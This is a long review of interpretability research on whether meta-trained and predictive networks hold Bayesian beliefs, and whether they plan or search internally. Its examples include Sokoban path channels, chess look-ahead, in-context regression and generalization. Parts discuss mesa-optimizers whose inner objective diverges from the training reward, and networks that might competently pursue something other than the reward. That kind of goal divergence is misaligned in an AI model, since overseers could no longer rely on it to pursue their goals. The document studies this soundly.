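Training on reward alone may cause non-minimal states. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) tests this by comparing standard RL² agents with agents that also learn to predict. Both kinds have a recurrent layer of 256 units that feeds a narrow "bottleneck" of 4 to 16 units, and the policy receives only the bottleneck's output. In the RL² agent, reward trains all of these parts. In the predictive agent, reward trains only the policy, while the recurrent layer and the bottleneck learn by predicting the next observation and reward. The bottleneck holds a probability distribution like VariBAD's, with a similar penalty on changes from one step to the next, but unlike in VariBAD, the hidden facts can change during an episode.

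Kuo and colleagues used six classes of task:

- A two-armed bandit with win-or-lose payouts and 40 pulls.
- Bandits whose arms switch between a good and a bad state over 300 pulls, in three variants.
- The Tiger problem, in which the agent can open one of two doors or listen. A tiger behind one door costs 100 points, a treasure behind the other earns 10, and listening costs 1. Listening gives the right side 80% of the time, or 70% in a harder version.
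- A version of Tiger in which the tiger has a 10% chance of switching doors at each step.
- An "oracle" bandit with 11 arms and 6 pulls. One of the first ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The last arm pays at most 1, but the amount shows which arm pays 5.
- A cart on a track that has to find which of two positions is its goal from noisy rewards.

The Tiger problem shows how belief guides action. At 80% accuracy, one report that the tiger is on the left makes that location 80% likely, and a second matching report makes it 94% likely. Opening the right-hand door has a positive expected reward only if the tiger is more than 91% likely to be on the left, so the agent needs at least two more reports for the left than for the right. At 70% accuracy, it needs at least three more for the left than for the right. If the tiger can move, old reports become less informative, and a belief of 80%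 drops to 74% by the next step.

Both kinds of agent came close to the Bayes-optimal reward on the two-armed bandits, most of the Tiger tasks and the cart task. Only the predictive agents did so on the oracle bandit and the hardest Tiger task, where the tiger moves and reports are 70% accurate. On the oracle bandit, a player who pulls the oracle arm first and then uses the information earns an average of 25.55 without discounting, while one who tries the other arms one by one earns 14.4. RL² learned to pull the oracle arm first but didn't use the information consistently.

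Kuo and colleagues then applied the simulation test, with the Bayesian player choosing the actions. The table gives the average state dissimilarity for the bottleneck, multiplied by 100. "To belief" means that φ translates the agent's state into the Bayesian belief, and "from belief" means that it translates the belief into the agent's state.

| Task | RL², to belief | Predictive, to belief | RL², from belief | Predictive, from belief |
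|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Switching bandit, identical arms | 0.19 | 0.21 | 2.38 | 1.09 |
| Switching bandit, unequal payouts | 0.34 | 0.93 | 3.49 | 1.45 |
| Tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.08 | 0.31 | 8.04 | 2.92 |
| Tiger, 70% accuracy | 0.09 | 0.30 | 4.51 | 2.97 |
| Moving tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| Oracle bandit | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
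| Cart | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

On every task, the predictive agents' values in the last column are lower than RL²'s values in the column before it. Their bottlenecks therefore contain less information that the belief doesn't determine, although this comparison is fair only if the two agents' states are on the same scale. On the Tiger and switching-bandit tasks in the table, the belief could be recovered from RL² at least as well on average as from the predictive agents, and clearly better on some. RL² holds the belief in those tasks but stores other information with it. On the oracle bandit, the belief is harder to recover from RL² than from the predictive agent.

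The improvement is also limited to the bottleneck. For the recurrent layer of the two-armed bandit agents, the dissimilarity from belief to agent was 11.43 for RL² and 21.37 for the predictive agent. The recurrent layer carries information from one step to the next, and the bottleneck is a summary computed from it. So even the predictive agent keeps a fuller record in memory than a minimal belief, and extracts something close to the belief from it at each step.

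Kuo and colleagues also removed parts of the predictive agent's training. Without the penalty on changes to the distribution, the dissimilarity from agent to belief on the oracle bandit rose from 0.08 to 24.4, worse than for RL². But on one of the switching bandits, removing the penalty slightly improved the match from belief to agent. When reward also trained the recurrent layer, the match didn't improve consistently. Most of the benefit seems to come from learning to predict, and the penalty seems to matter more on some tasks than others.

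The predictive agents also did better on altered versions of the Tiger and oracle tasks, which Kuo and colleagues attribute to the agents' better representations. But predictive training could improve both the representation and the policy without one causing the other. On most tasks, RL² earned a near-optimal reward with a messier hidden state, so an agent doesn't need a minimal belief to act well.

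### The geometry of beliefs

Other researchers have looked for beliefs with a linear probe, a simpler tool than Mikulik's φ. A linear probe can only form weighted sums of a network's activations, so it can't do much of the computation itself. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) applied a linear probe to a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer has access to the whole sequence so far at every step, so it doesn't have to compress the past into a single hidden state. The residual stream is the set of activations that each layer reads and updates in turn at each position.

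The transformer learned to predict symbols from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. This process had three hidden states, so a belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, which one can plot as a point in a triangle. Every new symbol moves the point according to Bayes' rule. The points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, and a linear projection of the transformer's final activations closely resembled it.

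There is a reason to expect a linear pattern. If *b*ᵢ is the probability of hidden state *i*, the probability of any future sequence *F* is

*P*(*F*) = Σ *b*ᵢ *P*(*F* | *i*)

where the sum runs over the hidden states. Every prediction is therefore a weighted sum of the numbers in the belief. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) derives this result for a broader class of processes, in which a "predictive vector" takes the place of the belief. In the three-state process, the probabilities for the next symbol alone are enough to work out the belief, so a good predictor was bound to contain the information in some form. The more surprising result is that a linear projection could recover it.

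Later work suggests that this doesn't depend on the type of network. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports the same geometry in recurrent, feed-forward and hybrid networks. It also reports that the pattern depends only on the process the data come from, not on which of several equivalent models generated them. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), transformers build the pattern through their attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions and moves it within the space of beliefs.

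These networks only predict, so the results support the Bayesian view of prediction but not of reward-trained agents. The results do help answer the reviewer's complaint about φ, because a linear probe is much less flexible than a neural network with three hidden layers.

More training doesn't always bring a network closer to the Bayesian belief. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 small transformers on the three-state process for 10 million steps, ten times as long as in the original experiment. The probe's error fell smoothly, along with the prediction error. But when Farrugia-Roberts trained one transformer for 100 million steps, the probe's error stopped falling sometime after the first 10 million, then rose and seemed to level off.

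The error may have risen because the network was settling on a close approximation of the Bayesian belief, which a transformer of finite size can't represent exactly. Earlier in training, the network could have passed closer to the exact belief than the point where it settled. Farrugia-Roberts proposed a simple model of this kind after seeing the error rise. The model correctly predicted that the error would level off, though it didn't fit the measured curve in detail. Mikulik's prediction networks trained for only 10 million steps, so their convergence toward the Bayesian solution doesn't rule out a similar small, lasting difference in their hidden states.

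When a model is trained on ordinary text, nobody knows the hidden states of the process that generated the text. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief-like shapes in Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google. Using a tool that splits the model's activations into many simpler features, Levinson found 13 groups of features whose combined activity seemed to fill a triangle or a tetrahedron. Such a shape can be misleading, because separate features may each cover a different part of it without representing a mixture of possibilities. Levinson tested whether a point's position within the shape predicts the next word better than the best single feature does. Five of the 13 groups passed, either near the corners or in the interior, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

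Levinson also pushed the model's activations toward particular corners to see whether the text changed accordingly. One group that had passed the prediction test scored highest, at 0.42, but a random group reached 0.36. The top-scoring group seems to distinguish first-, second- and third-person text. It had passed the prediction test only near the corners, where one possibility dominates, but failed in the interior, where a graded belief should matter most. Levinson considers the evidence preliminary.

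## Whether trained networks search when they act

In the two-function notation for a network with fixed weights, *g* updates the agent's belief and *f* uses that belief to choose an action. The Bayesian account treats the two together because a Bayes-optimal policy needs both, but one can be much harder to compute than the other. In a bandit, *g* adds one to a count, and *f* can be a fairly simple rule based on four counts. In chess, where nothing is hidden, *f* does nearly all the computation.

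One of the 2020 reviewers of the paper by Mikulik and colleagues noted that the best value function for a two-armed win-or-lose bandit is very smooth and simple, but that nothing guarantees this for other tasks. In chess and Go, the step from the known facts to the decision is not simple, "which is why programs use lookahead". The reviewer added that the paper's recurrent agents "cannot do that as formulated". That claim is too strong for the two-pull game, but a network generally has little need to look ahead in bandit tasks.

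### Signs of planning in the two-step task

Wang and colleagues also looked for planning in the two-step task, a neuroscience game that distinguishes model-free from model-based learners. A model-free learner keeps a running value for each action and raises it when a reward follows. A model-based learner knows where each action tends to lead and, when it chooses, works out which one is likely to lead to a reward. Scholl appealed to this experiment in the 2020 debate.

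In Wang's version, each round begins with a choice between two actions. Action 1 leads to state A three times out of four and to state B otherwise, and action 2 does the reverse. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. The better state changes at random from one episode to the next, but the probabilities linking actions to states never change.

Model-free learners and planners respond differently to a reward that follows a rare transition. Suppose the agent takes action 2, which rarely leads to state A, but lands in A and receives a reward. A model-free learner repeats action 2 because a reward followed it, whereas a planner switches to action 1 because that action usually leads to A. Wang's network chose as a planner would, even though a model-free algorithm had trained it.

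A year earlier, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, had shown by simulation that agents without any planning can leave the same signature. They used a simplified task in which the good state pays 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the two swap from time to time. Three of their agents are relevant here:

- The plain model-free learner ignores transitions altogether, yet it passes the simplest test for planning. When its values clearly favor one action, it is more likely to be choosing the right one. Right choices lead more often to a common transition followed by a reward, so this combination goes together with repeating the choice. Adding one more variable to the statistical analysis removes the illusion.
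- The "reward-as-cue" agent remembers only where the last round ended and whether it paid. That makes four situations, and the agent learns a fixed response to each, such as taking action 1 after a reward in A. It passes the corrected test too. An analysis that looks several rounds back exposes it, because nothing before the last round affects its choice.
- The "latent-state" agent keeps a probability that A is currently the good state, updates it by Bayes' rule after every round, and responds by a fixed rule. Its choices look much like the planner's even in the longer analysis, and it earns about as much.

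The latent-state agent is a small example of an amortized Bayesian policy. It has a belief and a stored response, and it does not predict the consequences of its actions.

Wang's version of the task allows an even simpler player. A payout in A and a failure in B are each nine-to-one evidence that A is the good state. The player can keep a single tally *k*, adding one for either of those results and subtracting one for a payout in B or a failure in A. The probability that A is the good state is then 9ᵏ/(1 + 9ᵏ). Every round moves the tally by one, with a 90% chance of moving it the right way whichever state the player reaches, so neither action is more informative and exploring has no extra value. The Bayes-optimal policy is to take action 1 when *k* is positive and action 2 when it is negative. The lucky payout in A raises *k* by one, which is enough to make a player with a tally of zero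 switch, as a planner would.

Wang and colleagues knew of Akam's argument. They wrote in their conclusion that a model-free system with a suitable representation of the state could produce the same pattern, and that they suspected their own network worked this way. They thought more varied training might produce something closer to real planning, and cited earlier recurrent networks that had learned to approximate dynamic programming on random mazes. They expected meta-RL to yield procedures in "a grey area between model-free and model-based RL". The experiment shows that the network's choices reflect how actions lead to states. But those links were the same in every training episode, so training could have encoded their consequences in the weights.

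Better behavioral tests cannot always distinguish an agent that plans from one that doesn't. Akam and colleagues could tell their latent-state agent from their planner by fitting models of both to the choices. But their planner learned the value of each state gradually, at a fixed learning rate, while the latent-state agent used Bayes' rule, so the fit could pick up a difference in how the agents learned. A planner that used the same Bayesian belief could make exactly the same choices as the latent-state agent.

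Another remedy is to reverse the transitions occasionally, so that action 1 starts to lead mostly to B. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses this design because habits that link the place of the last reward directly to an action then stop working. The design would work less well against a meta-trained network. If training included such reversals, the network could keep a second tally of which action currently leads to A. It would then need only a table with four entries, one for each combination of whether A is the good state and whether action 1 leads there.

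The same difficulty affects a later agent with an added memory for past episodes. In *Been There, Done That* (2018), the second stage of the task shows a barcode-like cue that can trigger recall of an earlier episode. The agent learned to use the remembered result as a planner would, alongside strategies based on recent rounds. This policy is more sophisticated than the one Wang's network needed, but the evidence for planning is again a pattern of choices.

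### Plans inside a Sokoban network

The puzzle game Sokoban separates *f* from *g* almost completely. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push against a wall can make a level unsolvable. Everything is visible from the start and nothing happens by chance, so there are no hidden facts to form beliefs about. Any useful computation in a network's hidden state before the first push is therefore about what to do.

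*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, by Guez, Mirza and colleagues, introduced a network for such games in 2019. The network's hidden state has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for every square. The best-known version has three recurrent layers and runs them three times before each move. It has no built-in model of the game or planning algorithm, and ordinary reinforcement learning set its weights. It still rivaled agents with built-in planners, and it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. Guez's group took this as a sign of planning. But learned heuristics might also improve with time, so other researchers examined the network's internals.

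In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for planning: the agent forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on them. To find the plans, they trained linear probes on the network's hidden state at each square. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if it ever did. Another predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had computed much of the agent's future route and stored it square by square. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions form connected paths from boxes to targets.

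The paths grow over time, several at once, extending forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded plan came steadily closer to what the agent later did. Across snapshots from early training, the network began to solve more levels with extra time only once its plans could be decoded well with the probes.

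A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so the team also edited the plans to see whether the agent's behavior changed. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then added the pattern for "never" to the hidden state along the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. When they edited the agent's own planned path, the agent took the long route in 90–99% of levels, depending on the layer, compared with 28–34% for random patterns of similar size. When they edited the planned path of a box, the figures were 56–81% and 4–32%. The decoded plan also changed, and in their examples it came to include the rest of the long route without further edits.

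This is strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, and consists of examples in which the decoded plan switches from a shorter but blocked route to a longer one that works, or in which two boxes swap targets. Evaluating plans would explain these changes, but so would repairing a single plan piece by piece without comparing it with others.

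Under the 2019 definition, this difference determines whether the network is an optimizer. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) made the difference testable in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions. They define search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value, so a network can have a plan without having searched for it.

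Their copy of the network represented plans. A probe predicted box movements with more than 90% accuracy even 50 steps ahead, and edits to the hidden state redirected boxes on both simple and hard levels. The network also gained time to plan by sometimes walking in a loop at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step lowered its score by 0.1 points. During these loops, its plan improved about 60% faster than at comparable moments elsewhere. When the researchers gave it six steps of computation before its first move, about three quarters of the early loops disappeared.

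But Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't find the network comparing two plans at the same time and choosing between them, which search requires. They only saw it consider one route and later another. They also failed to find the value of each plan with a probe. How much extra time helped the network on a level was unrelated to how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine on that level. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in their sense, but said it might be searching with a measure they hadn't thought of.

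A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), a team with several of the same members, read the mechanism from the weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and reached a different conclusion. They found that no probe was needed. The hidden state has 59 "path channels", each of which stands for a direction, and a high value at a square means that a box there will go that way. Stopping these channels from carrying information from one step to the next reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

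The plan develops as follows:

1. The network activates path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. Its recurrent weights copy this activity to the next square in the same direction, or around a corner when the way ahead is blocked. Some weights work forward from the boxes and others backward from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values. The same weights carry these back along the path, which erases a dead end and lets another route take over.
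4. Where two routes leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

The last step is the comparison that the earlier study had missed. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

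Taufeeque et al. (2025) argue that the strength of a path channel works like a value. Targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the network uses it to choose between paths. They conclude from this that "agentic mesa-optimizers exist". They also identify a gap between the inner objective and the reward. Training penalized every step, so longer routes should have lower values, but the path channels don't record length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route links the box and target first. The researchers exploited this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

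Breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm, finds a shortest path without comparing the lengths of finished routes. It spreads out evenly from the start until it reaches the goal, so its objective is just a check for whether it has arrived. If that is enough, the Sokoban network meets the 2019 definition, with "this box reaches a target" as the objective, even if the winner of a race is not the same as the option with the highest score. If the definition requires an estimate of how good each outcome would be, the case is weaker, because the strength of a path channel depends on both how good a route is and how much of it the network has built. Fixed biases, such as a stronger weight for going down than for going right, also break ties.

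Either way, the network generates rival routes at run time and eliminates all but one, unlike a table of stored moves. Its design makes this unusually easy to learn. Its hidden state is laid out like the board, and it applies the same local rule at every square many times per move, which is already close to an algorithm for extending paths across the board. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network without this recurrent design, and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they still consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

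### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. Even without the search, the network plays strongly after a single pass over the position. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it processes the 64 squares much as a language model processes words. It was trained to predict the share of the tree search spent on each move in a position. The network is therefore amortized in Millidge's sense, since it learned to reproduce the results of a completed search, but it may also have learned to look ahead itself.

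In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested a chess network on about 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker network doesn't. Each puzzle has one winning line, in which the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. The team altered a piece on the board, recorded the resulting activations, and inserted them into a run on the original position one square at a time. In the middle layers, this had little effect for most squares. But at one layer, replacing the activations on the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%.

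They also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Removing this link, a single number among about 1.5 million like it, seriously hurt the network's performance in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe predicted the player's move after next from the activations with 92% accuracy. The network therefore represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead and reserve the word "search" for comparing several lines of play, which they did not test.

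Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this with 609 puzzles that have two good first moves, between which the network is split about evenly. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. The network's preference for each first move therefore depends partly on what would follow it, as one would expect if the network compares two lines. Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, though those were faint. But the size of these effects depended heavily on the pattern of squares involved, and Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. The experiment shows that later moves affect how the network ranks the possible first moves, but not that the network estimates how good each line's final position would be.

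Later work suggests that the result of the look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's output stage to its middle layers to see which move it would have played had it stopped there. In many puzzles, a middle layer produced the winning move but the final output was a different move. Using filters like Jenner's, they counted 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, against 23,601 solved ones. In almost half of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line ends in checkmate.

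The look-ahead still works in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's tests and found much the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. The difference is in the last few layers, which increasingly favor safe play. Most of the forgotten solutions begin with a sacrifice, and the network usually replaces them with a quiet move. When the researchers pushed the network's activations away from the preference for safety, it found the winning move again in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

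The network has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rates the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move the network chose. A program that ran the network on both positions and compared the ratings would nearly always choose correctly. That program would be an optimizer in the full 2019 sense. The network evidently doesn't do the same thing in a single pass, and it couldn't have used these ratings, because each requires a separate pass over a new position. The network looks more like the mixture one of Vendrov's commenters described, in which some look-ahead feeds into a set of learned preferences that can override it.

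The chess results also suggest that amortized training can produce more than stored answers. Leela's network learned to compute some of the consequences of its moves, even though it was trained on the finished results of a search and its design has no memory and a fixed number of steps.

### Fitting a model is not choosing an action

In *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues used the term "mesa-optimization" for something that happens in *g*. They argued that transformers trained to predict can, while they run, use steps of gradient descent to fit a small model to the data in their input. The small model exists only in the transformer's activations, and the transformer's weights don't change.

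A case with one unknown number shows how this is possible. Suppose the input contains pairs (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) that roughly follow *y* = *wx*, and the network has to predict *y* for a new *x*. The squared error is ½ Σ (*y*ᵢ − *wx*ᵢ)². One gradient step of size η from *w* = 0 gives

*w* = η Σ *x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ,  and the prediction is  *wx* = η Σ *y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ*x*)

The prediction is a sum over the earlier examples, each weighted by the product of its *x*ᵢ and the new *x*. Attention computes a similar sum over the contents of earlier positions, each weighted by how well it matches the current one. Without the usual normalization, a single attention layer can compute the prediction exactly, and further layers can take further steps.

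It is harder to show that a trained network works this way, because gradient descent and Bayesian inference can give the same answer. Take the two pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), so that Σ *x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ is 8 and Σ *x*ᵢ² is 5. A gradient step of size 1/6 gives *w* = 8/6, or about 1.33. Bayesian inference with a normal prior for *w* (mean 0, variance 1) and normal noise of variance 1 gives a posterior mean of 8/(5 + 1), which is the same number. We cannot tell from the prediction alone whether the network took a gradient step or applied Bayes' rule, so a claim about gradient descent, like a claim about planning, needs evidence from inside the network.

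Researchers also disagree about the significance of the finding. In their 2025 Sokoban paper, Taufeeque and colleagues accept that such a transformer optimizes the regression loss but deny that this is agentic behavior. Jenner and colleagues count this line of work among the interesting cases of learned optimization, but point out that the models were built for research and could solve their tasks with one simple algorithm. A network trained on richer tasks might not learn to optimize in the same way.

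The 2019 definition is little help here. Gradient descent is an optimizer under that definition, so a network that runs many gradient steps internally would be one too. A network that runs only one step is a more doubtful case, because a single step amounts to evaluating a formula.

What the inner process optimizes matters more for the safety question. Fitting means finding an estimate that agrees with data that have already arrived, whereas planning means finding an action that brings about one outcome instead of another. If the left arm of a bandit has paid in 3 of 10 pulls, the best-fitting estimate of its payout chance is 0.3, whether the player wants to win or lose. A meta-trained agent could therefore run an optimization algorithm in *g* to estimate the payout chances and then choose an arm using a stored rule in *f*. It would contain an optimizer, but not one with a goal in the world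 that could differ from its programmers' goal. Another agent could update its belief by simple counting and then search for the best action, and only this second agent would be the kind that the theory of mesa-optimization warns about.

### Tests for search in a meta-trained agent

Researchers can check agents like Wang's and Duan's against each part of the definition that Taufeeque's group used in 2024. Most of the methods for doing this come from the Sokoban and chess studies.

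1. Look for rival candidates. At the moment of choice, the activations should contain more than one possible action together with its predicted result. In the Tiger problem, for example, these might be the reward expected from opening each door and the belief expected after listening again. A belief by itself doesn't count.
2. Look for a score that makes the difference. A researcher should be able to change the internal value of one candidate, leave the belief alone, and see the choice change to match. This is the step that Bush's interventions didn't reach, since they edited the plan itself and not a judgment about it.
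3. Give the agent time but no new evidence. If its choices improve, the extra computation went into working something out. The improvement should also be larger for decisions that require a deeper look-ahead. But an agent might use the time to finish updating its belief, so the researcher has to check that the belief has stayed the same.
4. Change what an outcome is worth. Psychologists do this with rats that have learned to press two levers for two flavors of food. They make one flavor unpleasant by pairing it with illness, then offer the levers again without any food. A rat that considers where each lever leads avoids the one for the spoiled flavor at once, while a rat acting from habit presses both as before. As Akam and colleagues explain, this was the standard test for planning before the two-step task.

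With a meta-trained agent, the last test has to use a change that training never included. If outcomes sometimes lost their value during training, the agent may have a stored response for that as well. Even with a new change, only success is informative, because a planner might fail if it doesn't register the change.

None of these tests is conclusive alone. The Sokoban network passed the extra-time test in 2019, but researchers took another six years to find the mechanism by which one route suppresses another, and they can still disagree about whether that mechanism uses a value. A convincing case would combine several of these tests and, ideally, an analysis of the weights.

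The main experiments on meta-trained agents were not designed to test whether the agents search when they act. Wang's group and *Been There, Done That* inferred the agents' strategy from their choices. Mikulik's group, and later Kuo's, tested what information the agents represent rather than how they choose actions. The agents in these experiments might be using stored responses or searching. Because the tasks are simple, stored responses explain the results with fewer assumptions.

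The Sokoban network comes closest to bridging the gap. It has a memory, and Taufeeque's group trained its copy by reinforcement learning on 900,000 different levels, which form a family of related tasks. The only thing missing is hidden information, because every level is in full view. If some targets were worthless and the agent had to discover which ones by pushing boxes onto them, it would need a belief about the targets and a route that took this belief into account. Researchers already know where in such a network to look for the route.

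## What the agents do on tasks unlike those they were trained on

Mikulik's group tested its networks only on the kinds of task they had trained on. On those tasks, the Bayesian theorem describes the best behavior, and a lookup table, a look-ahead program or a general method of learning could all produce it. The theorem doesn't cover other tasks, so networks that behaved identically in training may differ on them. A network might treat a new task as one it already knows, learn it from scratch, break down, or competently pursue something other than the reward.

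### A fair coin among biased ones

Suppose a network learns to predict tosses of coins that come up heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with both kinds equally common. As with the earlier coin that favored one side by 75% to 25%, only *k*, the number of heads so far minus the number of tails, matters. Each toss now changes the odds by a factor of four, so the Bayesian forecast for heads is

0.2 + 0.6 × 4ᵏ/(1 + 4ᵏ)

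The forecast is 0.5 with equal numbers of heads and tails, 0.68 with one more head than tails, 0.76 with two more and 0.79 with three more.

If the network is given a fair coin, its forecast never settles at 0.5, because the prior contains no fair coin. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails are equal only about 8% of the time. Otherwise they differ by at least two, which puts the forecast above 0.76 or below 0.24. More tosses don't help, because the difference tends to grow.

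A predictor that uses the formula for a uniform prior, (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2), does settle at 0.5. Over 100 tosses of a fair coin, its total log loss is about 16 lower than the two-coin predictor's. On the training coins, its loss is about 1.1 higher per 100 tosses, so training favors the two-coin predictor only slightly.

Both predictors follow Bayes' rule using the same counts, and neither searches. Testing them on a fair coin distinguishes what Demski called task location from learning a task that training didn't include. A program that planned ahead with the two-coin prior would make the same mistake, so this test can't distinguish stored responses from look-ahead.

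The theorem specifies a forecast for every sequence of tosses, since the training coins can produce any sequence. But rare sequences barely affect the average loss, and sequences balanced between heads and tails quickly become rare as they get longer. About one training sequence in 500 has exactly ten heads in its first 20 tosses, while only one in 60 billion has exactly 50 heads in its first 100. After many tosses of a fair coin, the agent's forecast therefore depends on how it generalizes from other sequences.

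### Coins that change without warning

Genewein and colleagues ran the experiment closest to this example. Their networks predicted tosses of a coin whose bias changed at unannounced moments. In one training distribution, the bias changed at the midpoint of the sequence with 50% probability, could also change at the midpoint of each half, and so on for smaller segments. A second distribution placed the changes by a different rule. Exact Bayesian algorithms exist for both, and most of the networks came close to matching them.

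The researchers then tested the networks on sequences from a third distribution, in which the time between changes was equally likely to be anything from 1 to 256 tosses. An exact Bayesian algorithm with the wrong expectations about changes predicts less well here, and the networks mostly did too. Networks of every architecture trained on the second distribution had almost the same loss as the exact algorithm for that distribution. Networks trained on the first distribution did slightly better than its exact algorithm, but those that had matched the algorithm most closely in training seemed to improve on it the least.

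These results support the Bayesian interpretation outside the training distribution, where the theorem doesn't require the networks to resemble the algorithm. The networks seem to have learned a specific prior, including its drawbacks. However, the comparison used total loss, and two predictors can have the same total loss while making different mistakes.

Genewein and colleagues also trained networks on sequences of 256 tosses and tested them on sequences of up to 4,096. The networks fell further behind the exact algorithm as the sequences got longer, although the LSTMs still performed fairly well. The researchers regard this decline as a sign of amortized inference. A learned mapping may fail on inputs outside the range it was fitted to, while a program that does the exact calculation works at any length.

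### How many tasks it takes to generalize

A network can easily store two coins. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of training tasks to see when a network stops relying on the ones it was trained on. In each task, a transformer was given up to 16 examples of an input (eight numbers) and an output (a weighted sum of those numbers, plus noise), and had to predict each output from its input and the earlier examples. The eight weights defined the task. The researchers drew a fixed collection of training tasks from a normal distribution.

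They compared the transformer with two Bayesian estimators. The memorizing estimator assumes that the task is in the collection and averages those tasks, counting the ones that fit the examples better more heavily. The other, ridge regression, assumes that the task could be anything drawn from the normal distribution. Suppose each task has a single weight, the collection contains only the weights 1 and 2, and the data come from a weight of 1.4. As examples accumulate, the memorizing estimator ends up at 1, while ridge regression approaches 1.4.

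The transformer changed from one kind of estimator to the other as the collection grew:

- With up to about 64 tasks, it performed like the memorizing estimator. It was close to optimal on the tasks it had trained on and did poorly on new ones.
- With more tasks, it moved toward ridge regression. It did much better than the memorizing estimator on new tasks, but worse on the training tasks.
- Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the effect of further training reversed. Below that threshold, more examples of the same tasks made the transformer more like the memorizing estimator. Above it, they made the transformer more like ridge regression.

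Too little training on each task doesn't easily explain this. With 32,768 tasks, the transformer was trained on about 3,900 sequences from each in the standard run. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training it four times as long didn't move the threshold. Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the transformer had stored the tasks imprecisely. They blurred each task in the memorizing estimator by the amount that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still beat it.

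"Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression" calls the transformer's behavior "non-Bayesian" because it isn't optimal for the training distribution of tasks. This contradicts the prediction that training will find the Bayesian solution for that distribution. But the transformer behaves like ridge regression, which is also Bayesian under a broader prior, so the result doesn't show that the transformer stopped doing inference.

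Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to explain why a network would adopt the broader prior. They model its output as a weighted average of the two estimators' predictions. The log odds in favor of the memorizing one are

η = γ*N*¹⁻ᵅ Δ*L* − Δ*K*

Here *N* is the number of training steps, Δ*L* is how much lower the memorizing estimator's average loss is on the training tasks, and Δ*K* is a penalty for its greater complexity. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each estimator needs. They found the constants α and γ, and a third that scales the penalty, by fitting the model to the networks' outputs.

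A long list of tasks is more complex than a rule that covers them all, so the general estimator has the advantage early in training. The memorizing estimator has the lower loss, and this counts for more as training goes on. A network can therefore generalize at first and later lose the ability. Setting η to zero gives the time at which the two are equally weighted:

*N*\* = (Δ*K*/(γΔ*L*))^(1/(1−α))

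If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity penalty would make the change take four times as long.

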